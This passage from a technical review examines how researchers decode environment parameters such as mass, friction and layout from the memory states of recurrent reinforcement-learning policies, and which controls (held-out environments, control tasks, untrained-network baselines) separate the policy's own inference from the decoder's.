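| Large | 13.76 | 0.126 | 40.5 | 0.79 ± 0.022 |
| XL | not given | 0.305 | 45.0 | 0.83 ± 0.014 |

ADR entropy is the average natural logarithm of the range widths. The increase of 1.186 from Small to XL means the ranges became about 3.3 times as wide, in geometric mean across parameters. Accuracy rose by 0.15, about six times the standard error of the difference. The accuracy gains between neighboring policies are less certain; from Large to XL, for instance, the gain is 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.026.

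The paper doesn't say whether all four policies were tested on the same range of cube sizes, so the rise may not show that the XL policy inferred the cube's size more precisely. If each policy was tested on its own training range, the label became easier to predict as the range widened, because fewer cubes were close to the threshold.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that every policy estimates the cube's size with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 4 mm, and that sizes are uniform around the threshold. If w is the half-width of the range divided by 4 mm, the accuracy is

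$$1 - \frac{1}{w}\int_0^{w} \Phi(-u)\,du$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a range of ±4 mm, this gives 0.68. With ±9 mm, it gives 0.82. So a wider test range could produce nearly the whole reported rise without any improvement in the estimates. The 4 mm error and the ±4 mm range are invented for the example, but the second range matches the published one for the block, and a widening by a factor of 2.25 is well within what the ADR entropies suggest.

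A common test range would solve this, ideally one within the training ranges of all four policies. A wider range could include cubes unlike any the Small policy had trained on, and that policy's memory might behave strangely.

Training time is another possible explanation. Small, Medium and Large are snapshots of a single training run, so the later ones had trained for longer as well as with more randomization, and XL comes from a separate, larger run. OpenAI had another policy that could have helped to separate the two causes. It trained for 13.78 days with the same settings as Large, except that its environments came from fixed, hand-picked ranges, and it averaged 42.5 successes in simulation. A clearly lower accuracy than 0.79 when decoding from its memory on the same test cubes would have pointed to randomization, but the paper doesn't report a decoding result for this policy.

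### A walking robot with and without randomization

Siekmann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training ten LSTM policies with randomization and ten without it for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Each policy had two LSTM layers of 128 units and trained for 50 million simulated time steps. In the randomized condition, the simulator drew 61 parameters at the start of every episode. Joint damping varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default, and joint mass from 0.7 to 1.3 times. The most aggressive randomization was of the pelvis's center of mass, which ranged from −25 to 6 cm along the front-to-back axis.

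On the real robot, all ten policies trained with randomization walked until the researchers stopped the test at 40 seconds. Only two of the ten trained without it lasted that long, and the average for those ten was 11.7 seconds.

Siekmann and colleagues trained a decoder network for each policy to predict the physical parameters from the policy's memory states. For the front-to-back position of the pelvis's center of mass, the mean absolute error was 1.77 mm for policies trained with dynamics randomization, 41% lower than the 2.99 mm for policies trained without it. The mean percentage errors were 30.8% and 62.4%, respectively. Randomization brought no advantage for most of the other parameters, though the paper gives no error figures for those.

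The paper explains the pattern by how much each parameter affects walking. Varying joint mass and damping had little effect, so a policy could learn one gait that worked for the whole range. The center of mass varied too widely for a single gait to work, so the policy had to infer its position.

The decoder could roughly estimate joint mass even from a policy trained without randomization. The mass never varied during that training, so the policy had no need to infer it. Siekmann and colleagues suggest that an LSTM compresses its recent history anyway, and that this record contains enough information for a decoder to estimate the mass. If that is right, the decoder does at least part of the inference, and finding a parameter in a policy's memory is weak evidence that the policy has learned to infer it. The paper's claim that recurrent policies perform system identification (working out the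 physical parameters from observed motion) then depends mostly on the difference for the center of mass.

The size of that difference is hard to judge. The range from −25 to 6 cm is 310 mm wide, so if the values were uniform, always guessing the midpoint would give a mean absolute error of 77.5 mm. Errors of 1.77 and 2.99 mm are both tiny by comparison, which doesn't fit well with percentage errors of 30.8% and 62.4%. The units may be wrong, or the decoding test may have used a narrower range. Percentages are also a poor measure here because the range includes zero. An error of 2 mm is 2% of a 10 cm offset but 200% of a 1 mm offset. The direction of the difference is clearer, since the randomized policies have lower decoding error on both measures.

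The paper also doesn't state the decoder's architecture, so it isn't clear how much computation the decoder could do by itself. Nor does it describe how Siekmann and colleagues collected memory states from the policies trained without randomization. The decoder needs varied parameters to learn from, so these policies presumably had to walk in unfamiliar environments, and they often fell. In a separate simulation test with ten sets of parameters, they stayed upright for less than two seconds on average in four of the sets. When a robot falls early, its memory has less time to accumulate evidence, but the fall may also clearly reveal a displaced center of mass. Feeding the same recorded observations to both kinds of policy would remove this difference, although at least one would then receive observations that its own actions hadn't produced.

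### When the code moves

A decoder can also fail because the policy has started to encode the same information differently. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a simulated unmanned aircraft that flies to a destination among ten moving intruders. The aircraft receives the destination's direction and distance for only five steps at a time, then goes 40 steps without them. A policy without memory succeeded in only about 10% of flights, even with just three intruders.

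Conrad and colleagues fitted ridge decoders to the 64-unit hidden state, training on 250 flights and testing on another 250. The decoded quantities, such as positions and distances, change during a flight, so they are not environment parameters. The score, one minus the mean squared error for standardized targets, is close to R². It was 0.80 to 0.86 for the aircraft's own position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest intruder. The hidden state also retained information about past values of these quantities, though less about older ones. Scores were 0.72 to 0.84 for values ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for values 30 steps earlier.

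The linear decoder scored highest, 0.91, on the policy's next action. The later layers compute the action probabilities from this hidden state, so it must contain everything that determines them. The score may be below 1 because the later layers are nonlinear, or because the policy picks its actions partly at random. A linear score somewhat below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden state lacks information.

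In the main experiment, an outside supervisor takes over steering the aircraft from the policy for 10 or 20 steps, then returns control. The LSTM continues to process observations during the interruption. Each interrupted flight is paired with an uninterrupted flight that has the same starting conditions. The obvious measurement would be to train a decoder on uninterrupted flights and see how much worse it does after an interruption.

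A decoder fitted before an interruption can score poorly afterward even if the policy still encodes the variable. Suppose one unit's activation equals a standardized variable x, and an interruption adds 1 to that activation. The old decoder is now off by 1 every time, so its score falls from 1 to 0. A newly fitted decoder subtracts the 1 and scores 1 again. If the interruption instead set the unit to zero in every flight, both decoders would score 0, so only the new decoder's score distinguishes a shifted encoding from lost information.

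Conrad and colleagues therefore used two adjusted measures. One subtracts an estimate of the error caused by the change in encoding, and the other fits a separate decoder to the interrupted flights. The adjusted scores still mostly fell after interruptions, with the largest and most consistent drops for past quantities and for the policy's action. Scores for current quantities fell less, probably because the policy can recover these quantities from new observations. Conrad and colleagues caution that even these drops don't prove that the information is permanently lost, and they recommend nonlinear decoders for future work. An interruption could, for example, leave a variable in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can recover.

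They also tested the memory's effect on behavior directly. When the policy regained control, they replaced the hidden and cell states of an uninterrupted flight with those from the matching interrupted flight, leaving the aircraft's position and current observation unchanged. This increased the collision rate by 4.6%. Like OpenAI's memory resets, the swap shows that the policy depends on its memory, but it doesn't show which part of the memory's contents was responsible for the effect.

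The same check would help with environment parameters, because a policy may change how it encodes friction during an episode even though friction itself stays fixed. A researcher could train a separate decoder at each of several time steps and test each one at all of those steps. If each decoder does well at its own time step and badly at the others, the parameter can still be decoded but its encoding changes over time. For the robot hand, this would show whether the plateau in the entropy curve comes from the policy or from a decoder trained at 4.8 seconds.

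### Missing comparisons between decoder types

These studies don't show how much decoder type matters for recurrent policies. Akkaya and colleagues used only an MLP, Conrad and colleagues used only ridge regression, and Siekmann and colleagues don't specify the network they used. Pan and colleagues fitted linear decoders to an LSTM walking policy, but they had trained that policy with an extra loss that made physical variables easier to recover.

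Researchers do use both linear and nonlinear decoders on other networks. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) applies linear decoders and MLPs to a non-recurrent robot policy to predict how a state embedding will change over the next several steps. Its linear decoders use a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares ordinary linear regression with an MLP with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. For one model, it adds an MLP that receives three consecutive activation vectors, because that model's representation covers a short stretch of time. With a recurrent policy, such a window would make the result harder to interpret, since the decoder could combine evidence across time steps itself.

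No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fit both a linear and a nonlinear decoder to the same recurrent policy. The best-supported result here is that the cube's size can be decoded, so it is unclear whether a weighted sum is enough to recover it or an MLP is needed.

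## When an expressive decoder solves the problem itself

When an MLP decodes the size of the cube in a robot hand, some of its accuracy may come from the MLP's computation rather than from an estimate the policy made. Even if the policy never estimated the parameter, a decoder can score well by memorizing which label goes with which environment or by inferring the parameter from raw evidence in the memory state. Testing on held-out environments, as OpenAI did, detects memorization but not inference by the decoder, because a correct method for inferring a cube's size also works on new cubes.

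### Memorized environments and inferred parameters

Suppose a simulator draws a mass and a joint damping independently for each of 100 environments, and the policy's memory state encodes the damping but nothing about the mass. A researcher records ten episodes in each environment, trains an MLP to predict the mass from the memory state on eight of them, and tests it on the other two. Because each environment has a different damping, the damping identifies the environment. With enough capacity, the MLP can learn that a damping of 0.83 goes with a mass of 0.31 kg, a damping of 0.84 with 0.12 kg, and so on for all 100 environments. It then predicts the mass in the test episodes almost perfectly, even though the memory state doesn't encode it.

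Testing on new environments reveals whether a decoder is looking up the mass from its training environments. If it copies the mass of the training environment with the closest damping, its guess is in effect an independent draw from the same distribution as the true mass. The expected squared error is then twice the variance of the mass, so R² is about −1. A decoder that averages over many training environments would get an R² near 0.

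Suppose the memory state holds the last push u and the resulting acceleration a, so the mass is u/a. An MLP can do the division itself, as in the puck example. It can learn the division from 700 environments and apply it to 300 others, so it passes the test that the memorizing decoder fails.

| Memory state holds | MLP, same environments in training and test | MLP, held-out environments | Linear decoder, held-out environments |
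|---|---|---|---|
| Damping only | high | 0 or below | about 0 |
| Last push and its acceleration | high | high | lower |
| The mass | high | high | high |

The last two rows differ only in the linear decoder's score, and a low linear score can have other causes, such as a policy that stores 1/m.

The activations of language models retain raw evidence from the input. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) trained classifiers to identify a particular word in a sentence from the activations at other words. Among the transformers, this information was spread fairly evenly over the whole sentence in BERT and over the later words in GPT, which processes text from left to right. In ELMo, which consists of LSTMs, it stayed mostly at the word itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that a classifier that can identify the neighboring words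 may learn a grammatical task from them, even if the network never computed the grammar. In their view, weaker classifiers and strong baselines help to estimate how hard a task is to learn, but don't justify claims about which structure the network encodes.

One experiment in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* passed the true state of a simulated cart-pole through a fixed, invertible nonlinear function. A linear decoder recovered the state poorly from the output, while a nonlinear decoder recovered it with an R² of 1. The nonlinear decoder must have inverted the function itself.

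Networks can also learn to infer environment parameters from observations. Zhou and colleagues trained one to do this and report a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵ when two parameters varied, but about 10⁻² when eight varied in Hopper. The first error may be misleadingly low if they measured it on their grid of 25 environments, because the network could have learned to recognize those 25 cases.

A stronger decoder doesn't always recover more. Allchin trained agents in environments that each contained a hidden automaton, a simple machine that switches between a few states. For 106 automata, a linear decoder could not adequately recover the state from the agent's features, and an MLP also failed on 103 of them. An MLP can infer the state only if the features contain enough evidence of it, and in these cases they apparently did not.

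### Splitting the data by environment

Holding out whole parameter draws, not just episodes, rules out memorization. Choosing the ridge penalty, MLP size and stopping point also requires separate validation environments, because choosing them by test score makes that score too optimistic.

This split also shows how little independent data there is. Suppose a decoder is tested on 100 memory states from each of 300 held-out environments, classifies 80% of the environments correctly, and rarely changes its answer within an episode. The standard error of its accuracy is then √(0.8 × 0.2/300), or 0.023. Treating the 30,000 memory states as independent would give 0.0023, which is ten times too small.

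Testing on held-out environments doesn't remove every shortcut. If heavy robots tend to fall early, late memory states come mostly from light robots, so a decoder trained on all time steps can partly predict mass from elapsed time. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robot policies that take camera images and verbal instructions. It reports results for linear decoders with data split by demonstration and by task, then compares pairs of examples from the same task and time step. Decoding an environment parameter at one fixed time step provides a similar control for elapsed time.

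The agent's behavior can also inflate a decoder's score, because it determines which situations appear in the data. When Allchin replaced the agent's play with uniformly random play, one automaton's recovery score fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and the linear decoder failed on ten more automata.

Correlations between parameters create another shortcut. In *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) studied a quadrotor policy that summarizes its recent history in eight numbers. They note that a heavy quadrotor can move exactly like a lighter one with weaker motors, so no decoder can tell the two apart from their motion. But if the simulator gives heavy vehicles longer arms, a decoder can predict the mass from the arm length. That decoder will pass a test on new vehicles from the same simulator but fail once the researcher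 draws mass and arm length independently.

Zhang and colleagues train a decoder that outputs a range of plausible physical models, each with 19 parameters. The decoder has about 5 million weights and 20,000 training examples, or about 13 weights for every target value, which gives it ample capacity to memorize the training data.

### Control tasks for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorization directly. They decoded grammatical properties from the first LSTM layer of ELMo and worried that the decoder might just memorize which label usually goes with each word. Their control task for parts of speech works as follows.

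1. For every word type, meaning every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
3. Train a decoder of the same design on these labels and test it on other sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

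ELMo can't have computed the control tags, because they are arbitrary. The decoder has to learn them word by word, which it can do only for words in its training data. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

The second task was to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. In "the dog slept", for example, "dog" depends on "slept". The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. A bilinear decoder replaced the linear one. It scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations.

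Each table cell gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task and selectivity, in percentage points. By default, the MLPs had 1,000 units per hidden layer, and no decoder had regularization. For the tuned versions, Hewitt and Liang hand-picked settings with high selectivity.

| Decoder | Part of speech | Grammatical dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 |
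| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

For parts of speech, the default MLP beat the linear decoder by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task, so its tiny advantage on the real task may come from its greater ability to memorize. The linear decoder also memorized a lot, getting 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right. For dependencies, the MLPs were clearly more accurate on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear decoder may be unable to recover some information about sentence structure.

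Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity for parts of speech with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked best for dependencies. Training on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech but lowered accuracy a lot on dependencies. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech but helped the MLPs on dependencies.

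Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular method at the time. It didn't reliably help the MLPs, but it did help the bilinear decoder, whose selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default value, but its table shows that this figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

Some later work uses a small MLP to limit memorization while still detecting nonlinear features. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, uses one hidden layer of 50 units. For environment parameters, limits on decoder size and training data suppress memorization much more than they stop the decoder from inferring the parameter itself. Memorizing tags for thousands of words takes many weights, but computing u/a takes few, and the decoder can learn to do it from relatively few examples.

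Hewitt and Liang may have seen such inference in their own results. The MLP often labeled proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. The linear decoder made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the MLP detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them. If they are right, the MLP inferred a label that ELMo had not computed, and the control task doesn't measure a decoder's ability to do that.

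### Objections to selectivity

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) recommend choosing the most accurate decoder, however complex. They define the goal as estimating how much information the activations carry about the property, and a more accurate decoder gives a tighter estimate. On this view, the distinction between the network encoding the structure and the decoder learning the task is a "false dichotomy".

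They also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns a word's training label, or the most frequent label if the word is unknown, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Decoders also score lower on selectivity for memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. On the mislabeled proper nouns, they reply that the more accurate decoder makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead the researcher.

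The point about memorization is reasonable for language but weak for θ. A decoder that memorizes that "the" is a determiner has learned a fact about English. But if one environment has damping 0.83 and a mass of 0.31 kg, that pairing is an accident of the random draw, so memorizing it doesn't help the decoder predict the mass of the next environment.

Whether to follow the advice to use the best decoder depends on the question. A strong decoder is the right tool for testing whether the memory state contains any information about friction, but a poor one for testing whether the policy has inferred the friction, because it would score nearly perfectly even if the memory state were only a complete record of past observations. Pimentel and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that simple decoders may show whether information is in a form that is easy to use downstream, and they call for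 a rigorous measure of how easy it is to extract.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a different problem in *Probing via Prompting*. Instead of a separate decoder, they trained a short sequence of input vectors that prompts the language model GPT-2 to output the label. They ran the part-of-speech control task with this method and two ordinary decoders, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights.

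| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear decoder | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Resetting GPT-2 does not change what a decoder can learn by itself, but it sharply reduced control accuracy for all three methods. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a decoder can identify the word from the activations.

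The result from Li and colleagues seems consistent with Hewitt and Liang's point that a score depends on both the representation and the decoder, but it is a problem for anyone who treats selectivity as a fixed property of a decoder. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, the linear decoder was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). They suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to use. Comparing an MLP with a linear decoder on the same memory states is still informative, but comparing selectivity across two policies mixes the effect of the decoder's capacity with the effect of how recognizable each policy's environments are.

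### Random labels for environments

The obvious control task for an environment parameter gives each environment a random label C, for example by shuffling the true masses among environments. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines selectivity for any measure of performance, so R² can replace accuracy. But the control only works for words because the same words recur in training and test. In a held-out environment, C is independent of everything the decoder has learned and of the memory state. For any prediction g,

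$$\mathbb{E}[(C-g)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(C) + \mathbb{E}\left[(g-\mathbb{E}[C])^2\right] \ge \operatorname{Var}(C)$$

so the decoder can't expect an R² above 0, whatever its size. Selectivity is then just the score on the real task minus chance.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes the same argument for decoders that count how often a letter occurs in a word. No test word appears in training, so a decoder that memorized words would score at chance, and the paper concludes that control tasks don't apply. Its linear decoders were over 80% accurate at most layers. The split rules out memorization, but the decoder could still compute the count itself. A count is a sum, so if the activations recorded each occurrence of the letter separately, a linear decoder could add them up.

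Selectivity can be very misleading for θ. If the memory state holds u and a, an MLP gets an R² of 1 for the mass and about 0 for the random labels. Selectivity is then as high as it can be, even though the decoder did all of the inference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but that doesn't follow here.

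Random labels are still useful when environments recur or when nobody knows whether they do, as in the walking-robot study of Siekmann and colleagues. If a researcher shuffles the parameters among environments, keeps the original split and finds a control R² of 0.6, the decoder must be recognizing environments, and the original score is suspect. Shuffling the labels separately for every memory state wouldn't reveal this, because states from the same environment would no longer share a label.

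*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a different shortcut. Its decoders predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states at various positions in a chain of reasoning. They could score well by identifying the position and predicting its usual success rate. One control gives each position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 decoders in the main analysis outperformed the second control. Their probability of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. In the falling-robot example, a researcher could likewise shuffle the masses among the robots still upright at each time step. A decoder trained on the shuffled masses could still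 use early falls, but not any trace of an individual robot's mass.

### Controls for inference by the decoder

A control for inference needs labels that a decoder can predict in new environments but that are of no use to the policy. No published study of a policy seems to have used the two controls below, so the claims about what they would detect rest on reasoning rather than reported results.

One check is to train the MLP to predict a random function of recent observations and actions, such as the output of a small network with random weights. Computing this function doesn't help the policy. If the MLP can predict it from the memory state in held-out environments, then the memory still contains detailed observations and the MLP can compute the function from them. The MLP might then be inferring the environment parameter θ from those observations too.

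Because observations depend on θ, a decoder can partly predict some functions of them from a memory state that holds only θ. Suppose that u and the mass m are each 1 or 2 with equal probability, and consider the acceleration a = u/m, a very simple function of the observations. A memory state that holds only the mass predicts a with an R² of 0.47, because heavy blocks accelerate less. This result could be mistaken for access to raw observations. The researcher should therefore subtract the function's average value for each mass and decode the remainder. A memory state that holds only the mass then gives an R² of 0, while one that holds u and a can still give an R² of 1.

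Failure is harder to interpret, since a random function may be more difficult to learn than θ. To account for this, the researcher can train an MLP directly on the observations and choose a function that takes about as many environments to learn as θ does. The function should also depend on the observations that reveal θ. In the puck example, these are the first tap and the slide that followed, which may have happened long before the researcher reads the memory.

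The second control is a parameter that affects the observations but not which action is best. In the puck task, the simulator could show a second puck sliding on its own strip, with its own hidden friction and no influence on the reward. If a decoder recovers both frictions equally well, the policy probably retains evidence about friction whether or not it is useful, so decoding the first friction is weak evidence that the policy learned to infer it because it helps. Siekmann and colleagues ran a similar test when they decoded joint mass from policies trained without varying it.

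If the decoder recovers only the first puck's friction, training has probably favored information that helps with the task. But this doesn't show that the policy computed the friction. The policy may have kept only the first puck's speed and sliding distance, and the decoder may have calculated the friction from them.

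## Comparisons with untrained networks, fixed-environment policies and the current observation

Testing in held-out environments rules out memorization, but it doesn't show how much of a decoder's score is due to what the policy learned. To find out, a researcher can fit the same decoder to inputs other than the trained policy's memory and compare scores. The memory of an untrained copy of the network shows how much information about θ the architecture retains without training. The memory of a policy trained in a single environment shows how much is retained when the policy never had to adapt. The current observation shows how much of θ is visible without memory.

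### What an untrained recurrent network retains

A recurrent network with random weights still mixes its inputs into its memory state. Suppose a force u gives a block of mass m the acceleration a = u/m, and two units of an untrained network then hold

$$x = 0.3u + 0.8a, \qquad y = 0.6u - 0.5a$$

Nothing has been lost, because the mass is

$$m = \frac{u}{a} = \frac{0.5x + 0.8y}{0.6x - 0.3y}$$

An MLP can learn this formula. If u and m are each 1 or 2 with equal probability, the MLP gets an R² of 1.00 from the untrained network, and a linear decoder gets 0.90. A trained policy that had computed and stored the mass would score 1.00 with both. Training would then seem to add 0.10 with the linear decoder and nothing with the MLP, so it is worth running the comparison with both.

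*Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) notes that engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a random recurrent network and train only a model that reads the network's response. Chrupała and colleagues decoded speech sounds from three trained speech models and from randomly initialized copies. For sounds at a single moment, one of the trained models did only slightly better than its copy. They conclude that studies should always report scores for an untrained network.

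The advantage of training can be small even when the task depends on the past. In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021), an LSTM tracks which skills a student has mastered. With random weights and only its last linear layer trained, it scored 0.79 on two versions of a dataset, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 for the fully trained network. (The score is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one.)

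*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) fitted linear decoders for eleven chemical properties to the activations of a policy that builds drug molecules step by step. Decoders fitted to an untrained network with the same architecture did essentially as well on all eleven. For drug-likeness, the property that the policy's reward measured, the scores differed by only 0.005. A control with shuffled labels can't reveal that an untrained network does as well, just as it can't reveal that the decoder is doing the inference itself. However, the policy's input includes the molecule, so these properties aren't hidden from it as θ is.

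### When the untrained comparison is too easy

Untrained LSTMs forget quickly. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) reports that common initialization methods give forget gates of about 0.5, so a cell loses about half its contents at each step. In a test with zero input and no bias terms, a hidden state that started at 1 fell close to zero within five steps.

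Halving x and y leaves the ratio in the formula above unchanged, so a perfect decoder could still recover the mass. But the network adds new inputs to the old values, and the computer rounds the result. After 24 steps, the old values have shrunk to 2⁻²⁴ of their original size, roughly the rounding error of a standard 32-bit number near 1. If a policy taps a puck at the start of an episode, a decoder that reads an untrained LSTM's memory 50 steps later will probably score at chance. Any training that lengthens the memory would then look like learning to infer friction.

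A stricter comparison would use an untrained network that forgets slowly. With forget gates at 0.99, 37% of an input's trace remains after 100 steps. An untrained transformer doesn't lose old tokens as long as they remain in its context, because it stores activations for each one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that random transformers largely preserve the structure of their inputs, which would make them a strong baseline.

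A single untrained network is also a small sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test against many randomized networks. If B of them give scores $T_b$ and the trained network scores T, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With one untrained network, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 untrained networks. Using that many is practical because only their decoders need training. A low p-value means that the trained network's score would be unusual for an untrained one, though the difference may still be small.

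### An untrained agent on a trained agent's path

An untrained policy acts at random, so it sees different observations from a trained one. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) avoided this difference by moving an untrained LSTM along the trained agent's path, so that both networks processed the same journey.

Their agents navigate to a goal in simulated houses without vision. The input contains the agent's position and heading relative to its start, plus the goal, but nothing about the walls. The layout of the house is a kind of environment parameter, because it stays fixed for the episode and the agent has to discover it by bumping into things. The trained agent reached its goal in 95% of episodes in new houses.

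Wijmans and colleagues trained a large nonlinear decoder to predict the floor plan within 2.5 meters of the agent's path from its final hidden and cell states. They scored the predictions by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area covered by either. In new houses, the average score was 32.5% using the trained agent's states and 12.5% using an untrained agent's states.

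A second agent then received the first agent's final memory and had to make the same trip. This second agent is a recurrent network trained for the purpose, so it works as a very strong decoder. Its path efficiency was 85.0% with the trained memory, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. With memory from an untrained network, it did no better than with a memory of all zeros, and both fell 13 points short of the trained memory. Even a strong decoder therefore extracted nothing useful from the untrained network, but this may be because the trips can last hundreds of steps and a random LSTM had lost information about the early ones. The result shows that training matters, but not whether the first agent built a map or only retained the information needed to build one.

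The comparison was less clear for agents with a depth camera. The untrained memory scored higher on intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained memory scored higher on balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%), which is the average of the accuracies for free and blocked space. The measures can disagree because a decoder that marks everything as free gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, while its intersection over union for free space equals the share of the area that is free, which may be large. The untrained memory's balanced accuracy is close to that 50%. Wijmans and colleagues regard the result as inconclusive.

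### Decoder depth in Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, where an agent with a first-person view searches for colored objects in a randomly generated maze. The hidden property is again a layout. For the decoding benchmark, a scripted planner explored 30,000 mazes, and recurrent world models learned to predict the planner's observations. Pasukonis and colleagues then froze the models and trained decoders to predict which tiles of the maze are walls.

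Linear decoders did poorly. Accuracy rose with each added layer up to four, and further layers helped little. The paper attributes this to the target's use of fixed grid coordinates, which a model can't infer from first-person images. The decoder therefore also receives the agent's position and orientation, and has to combine them with the memory. Suppose an activation records whether there is a wall just east of the agent. It indicates whether tile 5 has a wall when the agent stands on tile 4, but not when the agent stands on tile 7. The correct prediction depends on a product of position and memory, which a linear decoder can't compute.

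The poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that the memory stores the layout in a complicated form. A cleaner test would decode the positions of the walls relative to the agent. The benchmark includes an agent-centered target, the object locations, but Pasukonis and colleagues report the decoder-depth comparison only for the walls.

They chose an MLP with four hidden layers of 1,024 units and over five million weights. They also considered the concern that a decoder this large could extract anything from the history of observations. The table gives the share of tiles the decoder classified correctly in new mazes, averaged over the second half of each episode.

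| Input to the four-layer decoder | 9×9 maze | 15×15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Current image, no memory | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| Best trained recurrent model | 94.0% | 80.5% |
| Recurrent model trained to predict the walls | 99.7% | 88.5% |

In the small maze, the best model reaches 94.0% accuracy, 13.2 points above a constant guess, which gets 80.8% because most tiles are the same in every maze. The current image accounts for 3.3 of those 13.2 points. In the large maze, the best model beats the current image by only 1.8 points. The last row shows that the observations contained more information about the walls than the best model's decoder recovered.

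Pasukonis and colleagues give two reasons for trusting the four-layer decoder. Adding more layers didn't help, and the same decoder did only marginally better than the constant guess when they trained it on an untrained model. The second reason is stronger. If the decoder could reconstruct the maze from any mixture of past inputs, it should also have worked on the untrained model, whereas the lack of improvement beyond four layers might only mean that four layers are enough for the computation.

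The untrained model may have failed because it lost the early images, or because its random image encoder made the walls hard to recognize. Joining a trained image encoder to an untrained recurrent network would separate these causes. The trained model might also have stored a series of local views that the decoder assembled into a map. Comparison with an untrained network can't rule this out, because the two networks differ in both what they retain and what they compute.

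### Policies trained in one environment

Training changes a network in many ways that have nothing to do with θ. A walking policy has to store recent movements to keep the robot balanced, even if the robot's mass never varies, so a policy trained in one fixed environment develops this memory without any pressure to adapt. If a decoder gets an R² of 0.3 from an untrained network, 0.6 from a fixed-environment policy and 0.7 from a policy trained with domain randomization, most of the gain from training comes from learning the task. The need to adapt accounts for at most the last 0.1. Siekmann and colleagues found no such difference between the two trained policies for most of the parameters in the walking-robot study.

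A policy trained in randomized environments may infer θ even if an MLP decodes θ equally well from its memory and from that of a fixed-environment policy. Both memories may hold enough evidence for the MLP to recover θ, while only the randomized policy computes an estimate of θ from it. A linear decoder might then recover θ more accurately from the randomized policy's memory.

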